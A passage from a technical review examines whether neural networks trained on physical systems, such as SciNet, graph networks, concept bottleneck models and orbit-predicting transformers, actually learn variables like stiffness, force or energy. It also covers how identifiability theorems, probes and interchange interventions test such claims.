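Training can still favor one set of coordinates. SciNet adds noise to each latent separately, and its KL penalty increases with the precision of each latent. If the answers depend strongly on stiffness and weakly on damping, the penalty is lowest when one latent stores stiffness precisely and the other stores damping loosely. Rotating the latents by 45° mixes stiffness into both, so both need high precision and the penalty rises. This may be why the pendulum's latents separated stiffness from damping. But training favors these directions because the answers are more sensitive to one than the other, and directions that differ in this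 way needn't be a physicist's parameters. If the answers were equally sensitive to stiffness and damping, the preference would disappear.

Locatello and colleagues also tested how reliably such preferences work. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven image data sets, using six methods that all modify the autoencoder's penalty, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds. The method accounted for 37% of the variance in how well the models separated the true factors, the method and penalty strength together accounted for 59%, and the rest came from the seed. They found no score computed without labels, such as reconstruction error, that reliably identified the good runs. For most methods, a stronger penalty made the randomly drawn latents less correlated but made their means, which researchers usually use as the representation, more correlated.

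### Data that rule out the rotation

The theorems that show the true variables can be recovered all add something that distinguishes those variables from their mixtures. One such addition is an auxiliary variable, and the true variables must be independent given its value. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) gives a class label, a domain and a time index as examples.

Suppose two laboratories record springs. Stiffness and damping both have a variance of 1 in the first laboratory's data, while in the second's, stiffness has a variance of 4 and damping still has a variance of 1. By the covariance formula, the latents rotated by 45° then have a covariance of $(4 - 1)/2 = 1.5$ in the second laboratory. They are no longer independent there, so we can reject the rotation. If the variance of damping had also risen to 4, the covariance would be zero and the second laboratory's data would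 not help us reject the rotation. The main condition is therefore that the auxiliary variable must change the distributions of the sources enough, and in different ways. For nonlinear mixtures, the theorems need more than two such groups.

Requiring the recovered variables to be independent of each other across time steps also excludes the rotation, as long as the two sources change at different speeds. If successive values of $z_1$ have a correlation of 0.9 and those of $z_2$ a correlation of 0.5, then $u_1$ at one step and $u_2$ at the next have a covariance of $(0.9 - 0.5)/2 = 0.2$, while $z_1$ and $z_2$ have none. This requirement can't separate stiffness from damping, because neither changes during a run.

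An experimenter can also intervene on the system itself. If she replaces only the damper, the distribution of one true variable changes, whereas both rotated latents shift. How much this buys depends on what one assumes:

- If the latents influence each other linearly and the mixing is linear, data from one intervention on each latent are enough. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (2022) also proves that in the worst case nothing less will do.
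- *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) allows nonlinear mixing. The interventions fix the latents up to order and scale if they are perfect, meaning that they cut a variable off from its usual causes. With weaker interventions the latents are not identifiable, even for linear mixing.
- With fewer assumptions about how the latents influence each other, a theorem that *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) reviews requires at least two perfect interventions per latent.

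### Sparse influence in physical systems

*Marrying Causal Representation Learning with Dynamical Systems for Science* (2024) treated estimating physical parameters as identifying latent variables, which lets physicists reuse theorems of this kind. In *Disentangling Dynamical Systems*, Baumgartner, Lei and colleagues (2026) proved a theorem specifically for parameters that stay fixed during a run. Their proof uses the fact that a physical parameter usually affects only part of a system.

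Suppose that parameter $\theta_1$ affects only the first of two objects and $\theta_2$ only the second, which makes two links. A network could store $\tfrac12(\theta_1 + \theta_2)$ and $\tfrac12(\theta_1 - \theta_2)$ instead. Each object's motion would then depend on both latents, which makes four links. A decoder that may use only two has to store the parameters separately. The theorem's conditions are roughly these:

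1. The network reproduces every trajectory, and different parameters give different trajectories.
2. Its decoder uses no more links than the real system.
3. The parameters' effects vary enough to tell them apart.
4. No barrier divides the possible states into regions that trajectories never cross between.
5. For each parameter, no other parameter affects everything that it affects.

Each latent then matches one parameter, but the latents can come in any order, and each one's values can be a smooth relabelling of the parameter's values. The user has to know the number of parameters in advance.

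SciNet's pendulum fails the fifth condition. It has a single moving mass, and stiffness and damping both affect its acceleration, so the theorem gives no reason to expect separate latents for them. Under a version of the theorem for links that are active only some of the time, damping would get its own latent if the spring went slack near its resting point, because only damping would act there. Stiffness still would not, because damping acts everywhere that stiffness does. One of the paper's test systems solves this by adding a second dimension. A particle moves in a plane on a spring that can go slack, with separate damping in the horizontal and vertical directions. The spring affects both directions and each damping parameter affects only one, so all three parameters satisfy the weaker condition.

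Baumgartner and colleagues trained several decoders on four simulated systems, eight times each. All the decoders reconstructed the trajectories about equally well. In the two systems that satisfy the fifth condition at all times, the decoders with a sparsity penalty recovered the parameters almost perfectly, while those without it scored lower and varied more from run to run. For colliding balls, where a ball's mass matters only at the moment of impact, a decoder with fixed links failed and one whose links depend on the current state succeeded. An ordinary transformer also did well on the balls, which the theorem doesn't explain. The researchers attribute this to a mild preference for sparse links in how transformers weight their inputs.

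These are simulations, and a real system has given much worse results. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) built a test from a tunnel with a coloured light source, two rotating polarisers and a camera. Three brightness levels and two angles control the system. They trained the 2023 method for interventions under nonlinear mixing on 60,000 images, including 10,000 for an intervention on each of these five variables. On images from a noiseless simulation of the tunnel, the recovered variables had a mean correlation of 0.891 with the true ones. On the real images it was 0.285, and five training runs gave very different results for how the variables influence each other. The real images did contain the information, because a network trained with the true values as labels could recover them. Gamella and colleagues suspect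 the cause is noise in real cameras and lamps, which the method assumes is absent.

### Inputs that go round the bottleneck

SciNet's decoder receives the question directly, and in the collision experiment the question includes the free particle's path after the impact. If every collision were perfectly elastic, the particles would exchange velocities because their masses are equal, and the decoder could work out the rod's angular velocity before the impact, $\omega$, from the question alone. The latent could still be the angular momentum $J = \omega - v_x$, but $v_x$ would work equally well, and so would $v_x + \omega^3$, since the decoder could subtract the $\omega^3$. The argument that the latent has to hold $J$ therefore works only if the collisions lose varying amounts of energy.

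In a graph network, the receiver's own features go straight to the node function. For a body on a circular orbit around the origin, with position $\vec x$, distance $r$ and speed $s$, the acceleration is

$$\vec a = -\frac{s^2}{r^2}\,\vec x .$$

The node function can compute this from the receiver's position and speed, so the messages could all be zero. It cannot do so when the simulations include eccentric orbits and varied masses. Baumgartner and colleagues' decoder similarly receives the initial state along with the latents. If it were trained only on circular orbits, it could compute the central mass from the initial state, and the latent for that mass could carry no information.

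We can test for such routes by giving the decoder latents from another run, chosen at random. If its predictions stay accurate, the side inputs were enough to make them. This test would not reveal a problem in the elastic collisions, because the decoder needs the latent there and the side input only changes what the latent has to contain.

### Extra information in a named unit

Units in concept bottleneck models can leak information beyond their own concepts because they typically output probabilities. For a "black wings" unit, 0.7 and 0.9 both count as "yes", so its output can vary between them while it remains perfectly accurate on its concept. The final stage can treat the two values differently, so the model can learn to use the difference to pass on other information, such as the shape of the beak.

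Almudévar and colleagues tested concept bottleneck models on pictures of a robot arm holding objects. The models had to name the object's shape, but the labelled concepts covered only other properties, such as colour. An ordinary concept bottleneck model named the shape correctly 99.9% of the time, while two variants that pass on only a yes or no for each concept did so 24.2% of the time. All of these models predicted the concepts with 100% accuracy, so the ordinary model must have sent most of the information about shape through units named for other properties.

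Good scores can hide the problem. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) compared two models that differed only in how much weight training gave the concepts. Both models were perfectly accurate on the concepts and on the task. When the researchers replaced every predicted concept with its true value, one model lost no accuracy, while the other fell 67 percentage points short of a final stage trained on the true concepts.

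The simplest remedy is to round each unit to yes or no, but a physical variable such as a spring constant would lose its precision. Parisini and colleagues found that giving the concepts more weight reduced leakage up to a point but didn't eliminate it. Almudévar and colleagues train a small network to predict each unit's value from the true concept, and penalise the difference between the predicted and actual values. On the robot-arm pictures, the strongest penalty removed all the extra information they measured, but accuracy fell to 24.9%. The weakest left accuracy at 92.7% and cut the extra information from 28.1% to 10.7% of the uncertainty about a property that no concept covers. Their penalty can handle continuous variables, but it needs labels for them, which SciNet and the graph networks didn't have.

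Espinosa Zarlenga prefers to keep the extra information and control how the model uses it. He gave a bird classifier 22 concept units and 500 free ones, and penalised errors it made when given the true concepts. The classifier identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for a model without leakage, and correcting its concepts still improved its answers. On average, 4.3 of the five units it weighted most heavily for each species were also among the top five in the model without leakage.

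Leakage scores don't detect side routes that bypass the concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed two scores proposed by Parisini and colleagues, which measure how much more the predicted concepts reveal about the label and about each other than the true concepts do. The lowest scores, 0.0017 and 0.0000, belonged to a model that predicts the label from the image without using its concepts. Its concepts showed little leakage because the label prediction didn't depend on them, so it makes sense to check a network for side routes before measuring its leakage.

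### Three checks on a claimed variable

The easiest check is to train the same network several times from different random seeds and compare the latents. If two runs predict equally well but their latents differ by a rotation or a curved map, the structure and the data do not determine the coordinates. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, because the shared data and training procedure could bias them all toward the same wrong coordinates.

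Another check is to fit a restricted map, chosen in advance, from the latents to the physical variables, and score it on runs that weren't used for fitting. The map determines which claim the score supports. For the two latents rotated by 45°, a linear map from both recovers stiffness with an $R^2$ of 1, so the layer holds stiffness. A linear map from either one alone has an $R^2$ of only 0.5, so neither unit holds stiffness by itself. A very flexible map would be a poor test because it could compute quantities that the network never computes. Some test runs should also come from a different sampling scheme. If stiff springs were always heavily damped in the training data, a latent for damping would fit stiffness too, and only runs that break this pattern would reveal the mistake.

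A latent can leak other information even when it fits $J$ almost perfectly. Suppose a latent holds $z = J + 0.01\,k$, where $k$ is another quantity, independent of $J$ and with the same spread. The fit to $J$ has an $R^2$ of 0.9999, yet a decoder that can get $J$ from elsewhere can recover $k$ by subtracting $J$ from $z$ and multiplying by 100. The third check therefore tests the residual, the part of the latent that the fit doesn't explain. It compares two models trained to predict the correct answer, one from $J$ and the question, and the other from $J$, the question and the residual. If the model with the residual does better on new runs, the latent carries something relevant besides $J$. A residual that only reflects a curved relation between $z$ and $J$ won't help, because both models already receive $J$.

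Almudévar and colleagues' leakage measure similarly compares predictions from the concepts alone with predictions from the concepts plus the units. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compares how well true and predicted concepts predict the label. Both measure what information is available, but not whether the network's own final stage uses it. We can test this by giving the decoder the fitted value in place of the latent, without retraining it. If the error rises, the decoder was using the residual.

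## Transformers trained on orbits without a bottleneck

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, has no designated latent that an experimenter would know to replace with a fitted value. It turns each item of a sequence into a vector of several hundred numbers, and each layer updates every vector using the vectors of earlier items. Information about a planet can reach the output through any combination of these numbers. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on planetary orbits. It predicted the orbits very well but did badly when they retrained it to predict forces.

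### Orbits as sequences of tokens

Each simulated solar system had one star and up to ten planets. The stars had 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's mass, and the planets had between a ten-millionth and a thousandth of the Sun's mass. The orbits ranged in size from 0.3 to 42 astronomical units (AU, the distance from Earth to the Sun). Each planet orbited its star according to Newton's laws, but the planets did not attract one another.

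Vafa and colleagues recorded the positions every week in half of the systems and every six months in the other half. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins between −50 and 50 AU, each about 0.014 AU wide, and gave the transformer the bin numbers as tokens. They trained the transformer, which had 109 million parameters, to predict the next token on 10 million solar systems, without giving it any masses, velocities or forces.

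On new solar systems, the model's predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. Its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead, than that of a baseline that repeats the last position.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues tested what the transformer learns easily when fine-tuned, meaning trained further from its existing weights on a small new task. They did not search its activations for forces. They call their test an inductive bias probe, but unlike the probes discussed so far, it doesn't read anything from a frozen network.

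A few labelled examples never determine a whole function, so every learner has to extrapolate. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to extrapolate in some ways rather than others. If the transformer had organised orbits by their Newtonian state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities), it should extrapolate with functions of that state.

Let $D$ be a small data set whose labels depend only on the state, and let $\hat m_D(x)$ be the fine-tuned transformer's prediction for the input $x$. For two inputs, the *extrapolative predictability* is

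$$\hat I(x_i, x_j) = -\min_{h \in \mathcal H} \mathbb{E}_D\big[\ell\big(h(\hat m_D(x_i)),\, \hat m_D(x_j)\big)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is a loss and $\mathcal H$ is a set of functions for predicting one answer from the other. In the orbit experiment, $\mathcal H$ contains only the identity and $\ell$ is the squared error, so $\hat I$ is minus the average squared difference between the two answers. Let $I^*$ be the same quantity for an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state. The inductive bias toward the state is then

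$$\mathrm{IB}(\underline s, \overline s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat I(X_i, X_j) \;\big|\; \underline s \le I^*(X_i, X_j) \le \overline s\big].$$

For example, suppose the state is a single number, three inputs have states 1, 1.1 and 3, and each data set's labels are the state times a random weight with mean 0 and variance 1. The oracle's answers for the first two inputs differ by 0.1 times the weight, so $I^* = -0.01$. For the first and third they differ by twice the weight, so $I^* = -4$. A transformer that extrapolated from the state would have the same values, so plotting $\mathrm{IB}$ against $I^*$ would give a line at 45 degrees.

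Vafa and colleagues made 100 data sets of 100 examples each, labelled with random linear functions of the state, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the transformer on each. The results were far from the 45-degree line. The fine-tuned copies gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in very similar states.

They argue that their test, unlike an ordinary probe, doesn't depend on how a network represents the state. This is true for the board game Othello, where each board position gets a random label, but not for orbits, because a function that is linear in positions and velocities is nonlinear in other coordinates. If a network stored the size, shape and orientation of an orbit and the planet's place on it, it would have nearly the same information, but these labels might be hard for it to learn. The orbit result is therefore evidence that the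 network doesn't favor one set of Newtonian coordinates, and weaker evidence that it lacks the information in them.

### Forces after fine-tuning

The force tests are easier to interpret. In the first, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force vectors on the eight planets of our solar system. They gave it the true force at 1% of the observations, at most ten points per planet, and rescaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit had length 1. The transformer predicted the forces poorly, while an oracle that received the true states and averaged the two nearest labelled examples did well with the same labels.

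This test hardly involves the law of gravitation. *The Dynamics of Discoverability* (2026) gives the reason for a circular orbit of radius $R$. The distance $r$ always equals $R$, so inverse-square gravity and a suitable spring exert the same force at every point:

$$-\frac{\Gamma}{r^3}\,\mathbf r = -\frac{\Gamma}{R^3}\,\mathbf r .$$

Earth's orbit is nearly circular, so the Sun's pull on it varies by only about 7% over the year. After rescaling, the correct force vector for Earth always points at the Sun and has nearly the same length. Predicting it doesn't require knowing how gravity changes with distance, so if the transformer couldn't learn it from a few labels, not knowing Newton's law wouldn't be enough to explain the failure.

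The second test used force magnitudes, without rescaling. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on 9,000 systems with one planet each, plus two labelled points from each of 1,000 test systems. Then they ran symbolic regression on its predictions for the test systems, using the true masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ and the distance $r$ as inputs. They did this for five samples, which they call galaxies:

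| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| True law | $m_1m_2/r^2$ |
| Galaxy 1 | $\left[\sin\left(\dfrac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)+1.45\right]\cdot\dfrac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| Galaxy 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| Galaxy 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| Galaxy 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| Galaxy 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

The same search recovered the true law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples.

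Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample, but their appendix doesn't support this. The five samples are random selections of 1,000 points from the same test set, and a single fine-tuned model made all the predictions. One model computes one function, so the formulas probably differ because none of them fits well and which one the search returns depends on chance. The formulas for galaxies 2, 3 and 5 barely describe a force. The cosine of a number between −1 and 1 lies between 0.54 and 1, so these formulas never vary by a factor of two, while the true forces can differ by a factor of more than a billion. The predictions evidently didn't follow Newton's law, but we shouldn't treat the formulas as laws that the network had learned.

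The comparison with the oracle is also uneven, because the oracle received the planets' masses directly. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but the mass has almost no effect on the planet's own orbit, so the transformer could not work it out from the positions. It could only have inferred the mass from the two labels per test system.

Another experiment by Vafa and colleagues partly answers this objection. They trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, in coordinates centred on their centre of mass. In these coordinates, the ratio of the bodies' distances from the centre gives the ratio of their masses, and the period and separation give their total mass. The transformer did badly again, and symbolic regression returned $m_1/e^{r}$, which at least decreases with distance but is still wrong. Hidden masses therefore can't be the whole explanation.

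They also gave three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet and ten force magnitudes, without saying that the numbers were forces, and asked for the remaining magnitudes. Most of the answers were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and we can infer little from it about later models.

### What fine-tuning can and cannot show

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it tests a different network from the one that predicted the orbits. If the fine-tuned transformer had predicted forces well, it might have learned to do so from the labels. It failed, but the original network might still have computed something like a force in a form that fine-tuning on a few labels could not turn into correct predictions, or training 109 million parameters on so few examples might have damaged the network.

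Fine-tuning does show what a network can easily learn. In the Othello experiments, models that scored higher on the inductive bias probe were generally better at learning new facts about the board, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97. So the probe has practical value, because it measures whether what a model learned before will help when a user adapts it to a new task.

Vafa and colleagues deliberately avoided examining the network's representations, and their conclusions are about how the models behave when adapted. Their experiments leave open whether force was decodable from the original transformer and whether the transformer used it. Later papers have nevertheless described the result as though it concerned the network's internals. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) reports that Vafa and colleagues used probing and showed that models "consistently fail to internalise Newtonian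 mechanics". Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, write that forces fail to emerge in the transformer's internal representations.

The transformer did not need to compute force to predict the orbits. A planet attracted only by its star moves on a fixed ellipse, so a network can work out the ellipse and how fast the planet moves along it from earlier positions, then continue the curve. Cranmer and colleagues' unpenalised graph network also predicted well without force-like messages. Similarly, a model trained on Othello kept the information it needed to predict the next move. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to output the board, it often put pieces on the wrong squares but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

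### Did tokens scramble the positions?

Liu and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure in the released transformer's input layer. This layer assigns each of the 7,000 bins its own vector of 768 numbers, initially random. Before training, the vectors for two neighbouring bins are therefore no more alike than those for two bins at opposite ends of the solar system, and the network has to learn from data which bins are neighbours.

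The network learned this only partly. A linear readout recovered the coordinates from the trained vectors with an $R^2$ of about 0.86. When Liu and colleagues used the readout to draw a circular orbit, it came out as four fuzzy clumps. They argue that a network without an accurate map can't compute distances reliably, let alone forces.

To study the problem on a small scale, they trained transformers on sine waves and varied the number of training tokens $D$ and bins $V$. The share of variance that the readout missed followed

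$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}.$$

Doubling the data cut this share by a factor of about 2.2, and halving the number of bins cut it by about 2.5. The formula fails at larger scales. With 20 billion tokens and 7,000 bins, it predicts a missing share of about $10^{-7}$, but the measured share for the planets is 0.14. Liu and colleagues found that the gains from more data slow considerably.

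Liu and colleagues call the poor map a "deal breaker", which overstates the problem. Every bin has its own vector, so the input layer loses no information beyond the rounding, and later layers can combine the vectors in nonlinear ways, as they acknowledge. The transformer must have handled positions well enough to follow orbits for 100 steps. The poor map is a better explanation for the failed fine-tuning. Pointing an arrow at the Sun is easy for a network that receives coordinates, but much harder to learn from ten labels if neighbouring positions have dissimilar vectors.

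Liu and colleagues then changed the training in three ways. They describe each change as adding an inductive bias:

- **Spatial smoothness.** The network receives and predicts the coordinates as continuous numbers, so nearby points have nearby inputs from the start. (Using fewer bins is their alternative.)
- **Spatial stability.** When a network predicts an orbit from its own earlier predictions, small errors accumulate, and the planet may fall into the star or fly away. Adding random noise to the input positions during training teaches the network to correct such errors.
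- **Temporal locality.** The network sees only the most recent positions. The number it sees is its context length.

The noise explains why Liu and colleagues' results differ from those of Vafa and colleagues, who had earlier tried continuous coordinates and found that tokens worked better. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, continuous coordinates without noise could also do worse than tokens when there was a lot of data, but with the right amount of noise they did better at every data size tested.

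### Two positions or a hundred

The third change determined which physical quantities a probe could read most accurately. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on single planets moving around a fixed star, with 100 positions per orbit at intervals of $\Delta t = 0.2$ and with $GM$, the gravitational constant times the star's mass, equal to 1. For a short time step, Newton's laws give approximately

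$$\mathbf r_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf r_t - \mathbf r_{t-1} - \Delta t^2\,\frac{GM}{|\mathbf r_t|^3}\,\mathbf r_t .$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of gravity. If a planet on a circle of radius 1 has moved from $(0.980, -0.199)$ to $(1, 0)$, the straight line leads to $(1.020, 0.199)$. Gravity shifts this by $-0.04$ in the first coordinate, to $(0.980, 0.199)$, which is the correct next position to three decimals. Two positions are therefore enough for a prediction based on force. With 100 positions, a network can also predict the next one by fitting an ellipse to the whole path.

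Liu and colleagues call the force-based method Newtonian and the geometric one Keplerian. To tell them apart, they trained linear probes on the activations at many places in each network and kept the best score. The probes for the Newtonian method predicted the size and components of the force. Those for the Keplerian method predicted the ellipse's two semi-axes and the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points toward the planet's closest approach to the star and whose length depends on how elongated the orbit is.

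| Quantity | $R^2$ with 2 positions | $R^2$ with 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Shape and orientation of the ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

As the context grew from 2 to 100, the scores for force fell steadily and those for the ellipse rose. (A caption in the paper's appendix has the two the wrong way round.)

The networks with longer contexts also predicted better. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the geometric method's tolerance of noise. The force-based method is more sensitive. In the formula above, an error of 0.01 in each of the two positions gives the straight-line part alone an error of about $0.01\sqrt{2^2+1^2} \approx 0.022$, more than half of gravity's contribution of 0.04. Fitting an ellipse to 100 positions averages out most of the noise.

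### Why a short context does not force a network to use force

Restricting the context creates a bottleneck in the sense that the prediction can depend on the planet's past only through the two points in the window, or four numbers. But these numbers are positions, and the network may process them in any way that gives the right answer. The restriction therefore guarantees less than Liu and colleagues claim when they write that by restricting the context "we force the model to abandon curve-fitting".

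A short-context network could even fit an ellipse. Every star in the data has the same mass, so two positions and the time between them generally determine the whole orbit, and probes recovered the ellipse from the short-context networks with an $R^2$ of about 0.9. A short context makes force more useful because the correction for gravity is the only difficult part of the calculation, but a network can predict the next position without computing force as a separate step.

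The probe score for force is also less surprising than it looks. Rearranging the formula gives

$$-\frac{GM}{|\mathbf r_t|^3}\,\mathbf r_t \approx \frac{\mathbf r_{t+1} - 2\mathbf r_t + \mathbf r_{t-1}}{\Delta t^2}.$$

If some layer holds the two input positions and an accurate prediction of the next one, a linear probe can approximate the force by combining the three, even if the network never computed it. A good score for force therefore partly reflects the accuracy of the predictions. This can't account for the whole score, because the approximation fails on small, elongated orbits, where a planet passes the star within a single step.

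Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their probes reveal only implicit knowledge and that they had to know in advance what to look for. They didn't change the force inside a network to see whether the prediction changed too. They also didn't repeat the force fine-tuning on their own networks, so we don't know whether the short-context transformer would pass the test that the original transformer failed.

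The choice of two positions also depends on the simplified data. Suppose one star has $GM = 1$ and another has $GM = 2$. At a distance of 1, gravity shifts the planet's next position by 0.04 around the first star and 0.08 around the second, and two earlier positions aren't enough to determine which shift applies. The stars of Vafa and colleagues varied in mass by a factor of ten, so a network with a context of two could not have predicted their planets accurately. It would need at least a third position to infer the star's mass. Liu and colleagues describe their three changes as minimal assumptions, and they are much weaker than building in Newton's laws of motion, as Lemos and colleagues did. But a context of exactly two encodes the assumptions that the law is second-order and has no hidden constants.

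### Conserved quantities in other unconstrained models

Researchers have also looked for energy and angular momentum in networks not designed to conserve them. Zhang and colleagues trained a recurrent network to predict a planet's velocity from its position, and took its success alone as evidence that enough conserved quantities exist to link the two. The same network failed for a particle in a force that weakens over time. However, a planet that repeats its orbit has the same velocity each time it returns to a point, so repetition alone could explain the success. Motion can repeat even when a system doesn't conserve energy, as in a pendulum clock, whose mechanism replaces the energy lost to friction.

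Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee conservation either. *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026) reports on a diffusion model that predicted trajectories with a mean squared error near $10^{-3}$, but the energy of those trajectories fluctuated 7,500 to 36,000 times as much as the true energy. These ratios exaggerate the error because the true energy of a conservative system hardly fluctuates, so even a small error is divided by a number close to zero.

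Liao and Cao repeated their pendulum test on other physical systems and network designs. For a body moving under inverse-square gravity, a probe recovered the angular momentum with an $R^2$ of 0.99, but replacing that component of the activations had almost no systematic effect on the predicted next state (a correlation of 0.04). The results were similar for energy in a small transformer given a stretch of a pendulum's motion ($R^2$ of 0.98, correlation of 0.02), and for kinetic energy in Poseidon-B, a pretrained model of fluid flow with 158 million parameters ($R^2$ of 0.92, correlation of 0.06). The results agree across very different networks, although the tests could again have missed redundant copies of these quantities. In a network trained to predict waves, the probe recovered energy with an $R^2$ of only 0.13, so a network may not even represent a conserved quantity in a linearly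 readable form.

*Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (Bao, 2026) reports a more positive result for DreamerV3, a recurrent network, trained on video of a frictionless pendulum. Without using energy labels, Bao searched for a polynomial in the network's internal state that stays constant along each trajectory and differs between trajectories. In three trained networks, this polynomial had a correlation of 0.967 to 0.975 with the true energy. Six untrained networks gave correlations from 0.17 to 0.908, so a correlation of 0.9 does not prove learning. Networks trained on a damped pendulum had no such polynomial, with correlations below 0.1.

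When the trained networks predicted further video from their own predictions, the polynomial's value slowly drifted. Bao corrected the drift at every step, which reduced the prediction error by 2.9%, 3.3% and 3.5% in the three networks. Holding a random polynomial constant instead usually made the predictions much worse, with a median increase in error of 54%. In one of the three networks, though, 3 of the 20 random polynomials worked better than the energy-like one, and the best reduced the error by 21.9%. Even in the other two, the improvement doesn't show that the network computes energy to make its predictions. A state with the wrong energy must have the wrong angle or velocity for the pendulum, so correcting the energy may help a network that uses only those two variables.

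*From Observation to Insight* objects that analysing a network after training does nothing to steer the training toward physical knowledge. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) tried to steer it in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*. They trained transformers of about the same size as the one in the 2025 study on 100,000 orbits and gave some of them extra outputs for force, energy or angular momentum. These outputs shared the network's layers during training but weren't used to generate orbits. Training on angular momentum improved the generated orbits. However, they also found that a more accurate physical readout doesn't automatically improve long-term predictions, which makes sense because the design doesn't make the next position depend on the readout.

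Christou and colleagues also trained models on images of pendulums and springs. In one version, the predicted motion had to come from a learned energy function, with a learned friction term where needed. Over 400 steps, this version's error in the angle of a simple pendulum was 0.22 radians, compared with 0.88 for a model that predicted image features and then read the angle from them. For a damped pendulum, the errors were 0.045 and 1.13. The more accurate version also received accelerations during training and a formula for the kinetic energy, so the learned energy wasn't the only difference between the two.

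## Tests that could stand in for a structural guarantee

To show that a trained transformer uses force, energy or distance, we have to find where its activations encode the quantity, change the encoded value, and check that the prediction changes by the right amount. This takes less work with SciNet because we only have to search a few latents.

### Changing the distance and nothing else

Suppose a network predicts one body's acceleration toward another of mass $m$ at distance $r$. With the gravitational constant set to 1, the correct answer is $m/r^2$. We suspect that one layer represents the distance in a particular subspace, spanned by a few directions in its activation space. An interchange intervention tests this by patching, as Liao and Cao did for energy. It takes the activations for one input, the base, replaces the part that lies in the subspace with the corresponding part from another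 input, the source, and then runs the remaining layers.

Let the base have a mass of 3 at a distance of 1, and the source a mass of 5 at a distance of 2. Without any editing, the network predicts 3 for the base and 1.25 for the source. After the swap, the network should predict the acceleration for a mass of 3 at a distance of 2, which is 0.75, a quarter of the base's. Other results are informative too:

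| Prediction after the swap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | The subspace holds the distance, and the later layers use it as expected |
| 3 | The later layers don't use the distance in this subspace |
| 5 | The subspace holds the mass |
| 1.25 | The subspace holds both mass and distance, or the acceleration itself |
| 0.375 | The later layers use the distance, but in a different formula |

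The last result could come from a network that computes the acceleration as a vector, $m\,\vec\Delta/r^3$, where $\vec\Delta$ is the displacement between the bodies. The swap changes $r$ to 2 but leaves a displacement of length 1, so the acceleration falls to an eighth. This network uses distance as much as the other does, but an experimenter who accepted only a fall to a quarter as evidence would wrongly conclude that it doesn't.

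The swap should also leave unrelated predictions unchanged. The acceleration should keep the base's direction, even if the source's bodies lie along a different line, and the predicted motion of a distant third body should stay the same.

Causal abstraction generalizes this method. The experimenter writes the hypothesis as an algorithm with named intermediate variables, performs the same swap in the algorithm and in the network, and compares the outputs. If the outputs agree for every pair of inputs, the algorithm counts as an abstraction of the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, which is 1 when every swap has the same effect in both. For a continuous output such as acceleration, the experimenter has to choose how close two outputs must be to count as agreeing. A correlation between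 predicted and expected changes would not be enough, because it would be perfect even if every change were half the correct size.

### Searching for the subspace

We rarely know in advance which directions to swap. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced a way to learn them, called distributed alignment search. It rotates the activations with a matrix $R$, swaps the first few rotated coordinates, and rotates back:

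$$\hat h = R^{-1}\big[(I-D)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + D\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big].$$

Here $D$ is a matrix that keeps the coordinates to be swapped and sets the others to zero. The network's weights stay frozen while gradient descent adjusts $R$ until the network's output after each swap matches the algorithm's. The experimenter then scores the learned rotation on new pairs of inputs.

The original method requires choosing the number of swapped coordinates in advance. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) replaces this choice with a learned mask that gives each coordinate a weight between 0 and 1.

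Geiger and colleagues found perfect matches for two variables: whether two items are equal and whether one word entails another. But they could break the entailment subspace down into parts that represented the identities of the words, which they couldn't do with the equality subspace.

A subspace that appears to hold distance could instead hold the positions of both bodies, with later layers computing the distance from them. We could check this by choosing a source input with the same distance as the base input but a different direction. If the subspace holds only distance, swapping in its value from the source should change nothing.

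This search trains the intervention to give the hoped-for result, which an ordinary experiment doesn't do. A high score on new pairs rules out simple memorisation, but we also need to know how well the search scores on a network that can't be using the variable.

### What the structure settles in advance

In SciNet, replacing all the latents with those of another run gives the decoder exactly what it would have received in that run. We therefore know the result without trying it. In an unconstrained network, an experimenter who edits one subspace has to find evidence for three things that SciNet's structure guarantees for the latent layer as a whole:

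- No second copy of the variable elsewhere in the network affects the prediction.
- The rest of the activations have no influence beyond what the hypothesis allows.
- The edited activations are ones that the network could produce from a real input.

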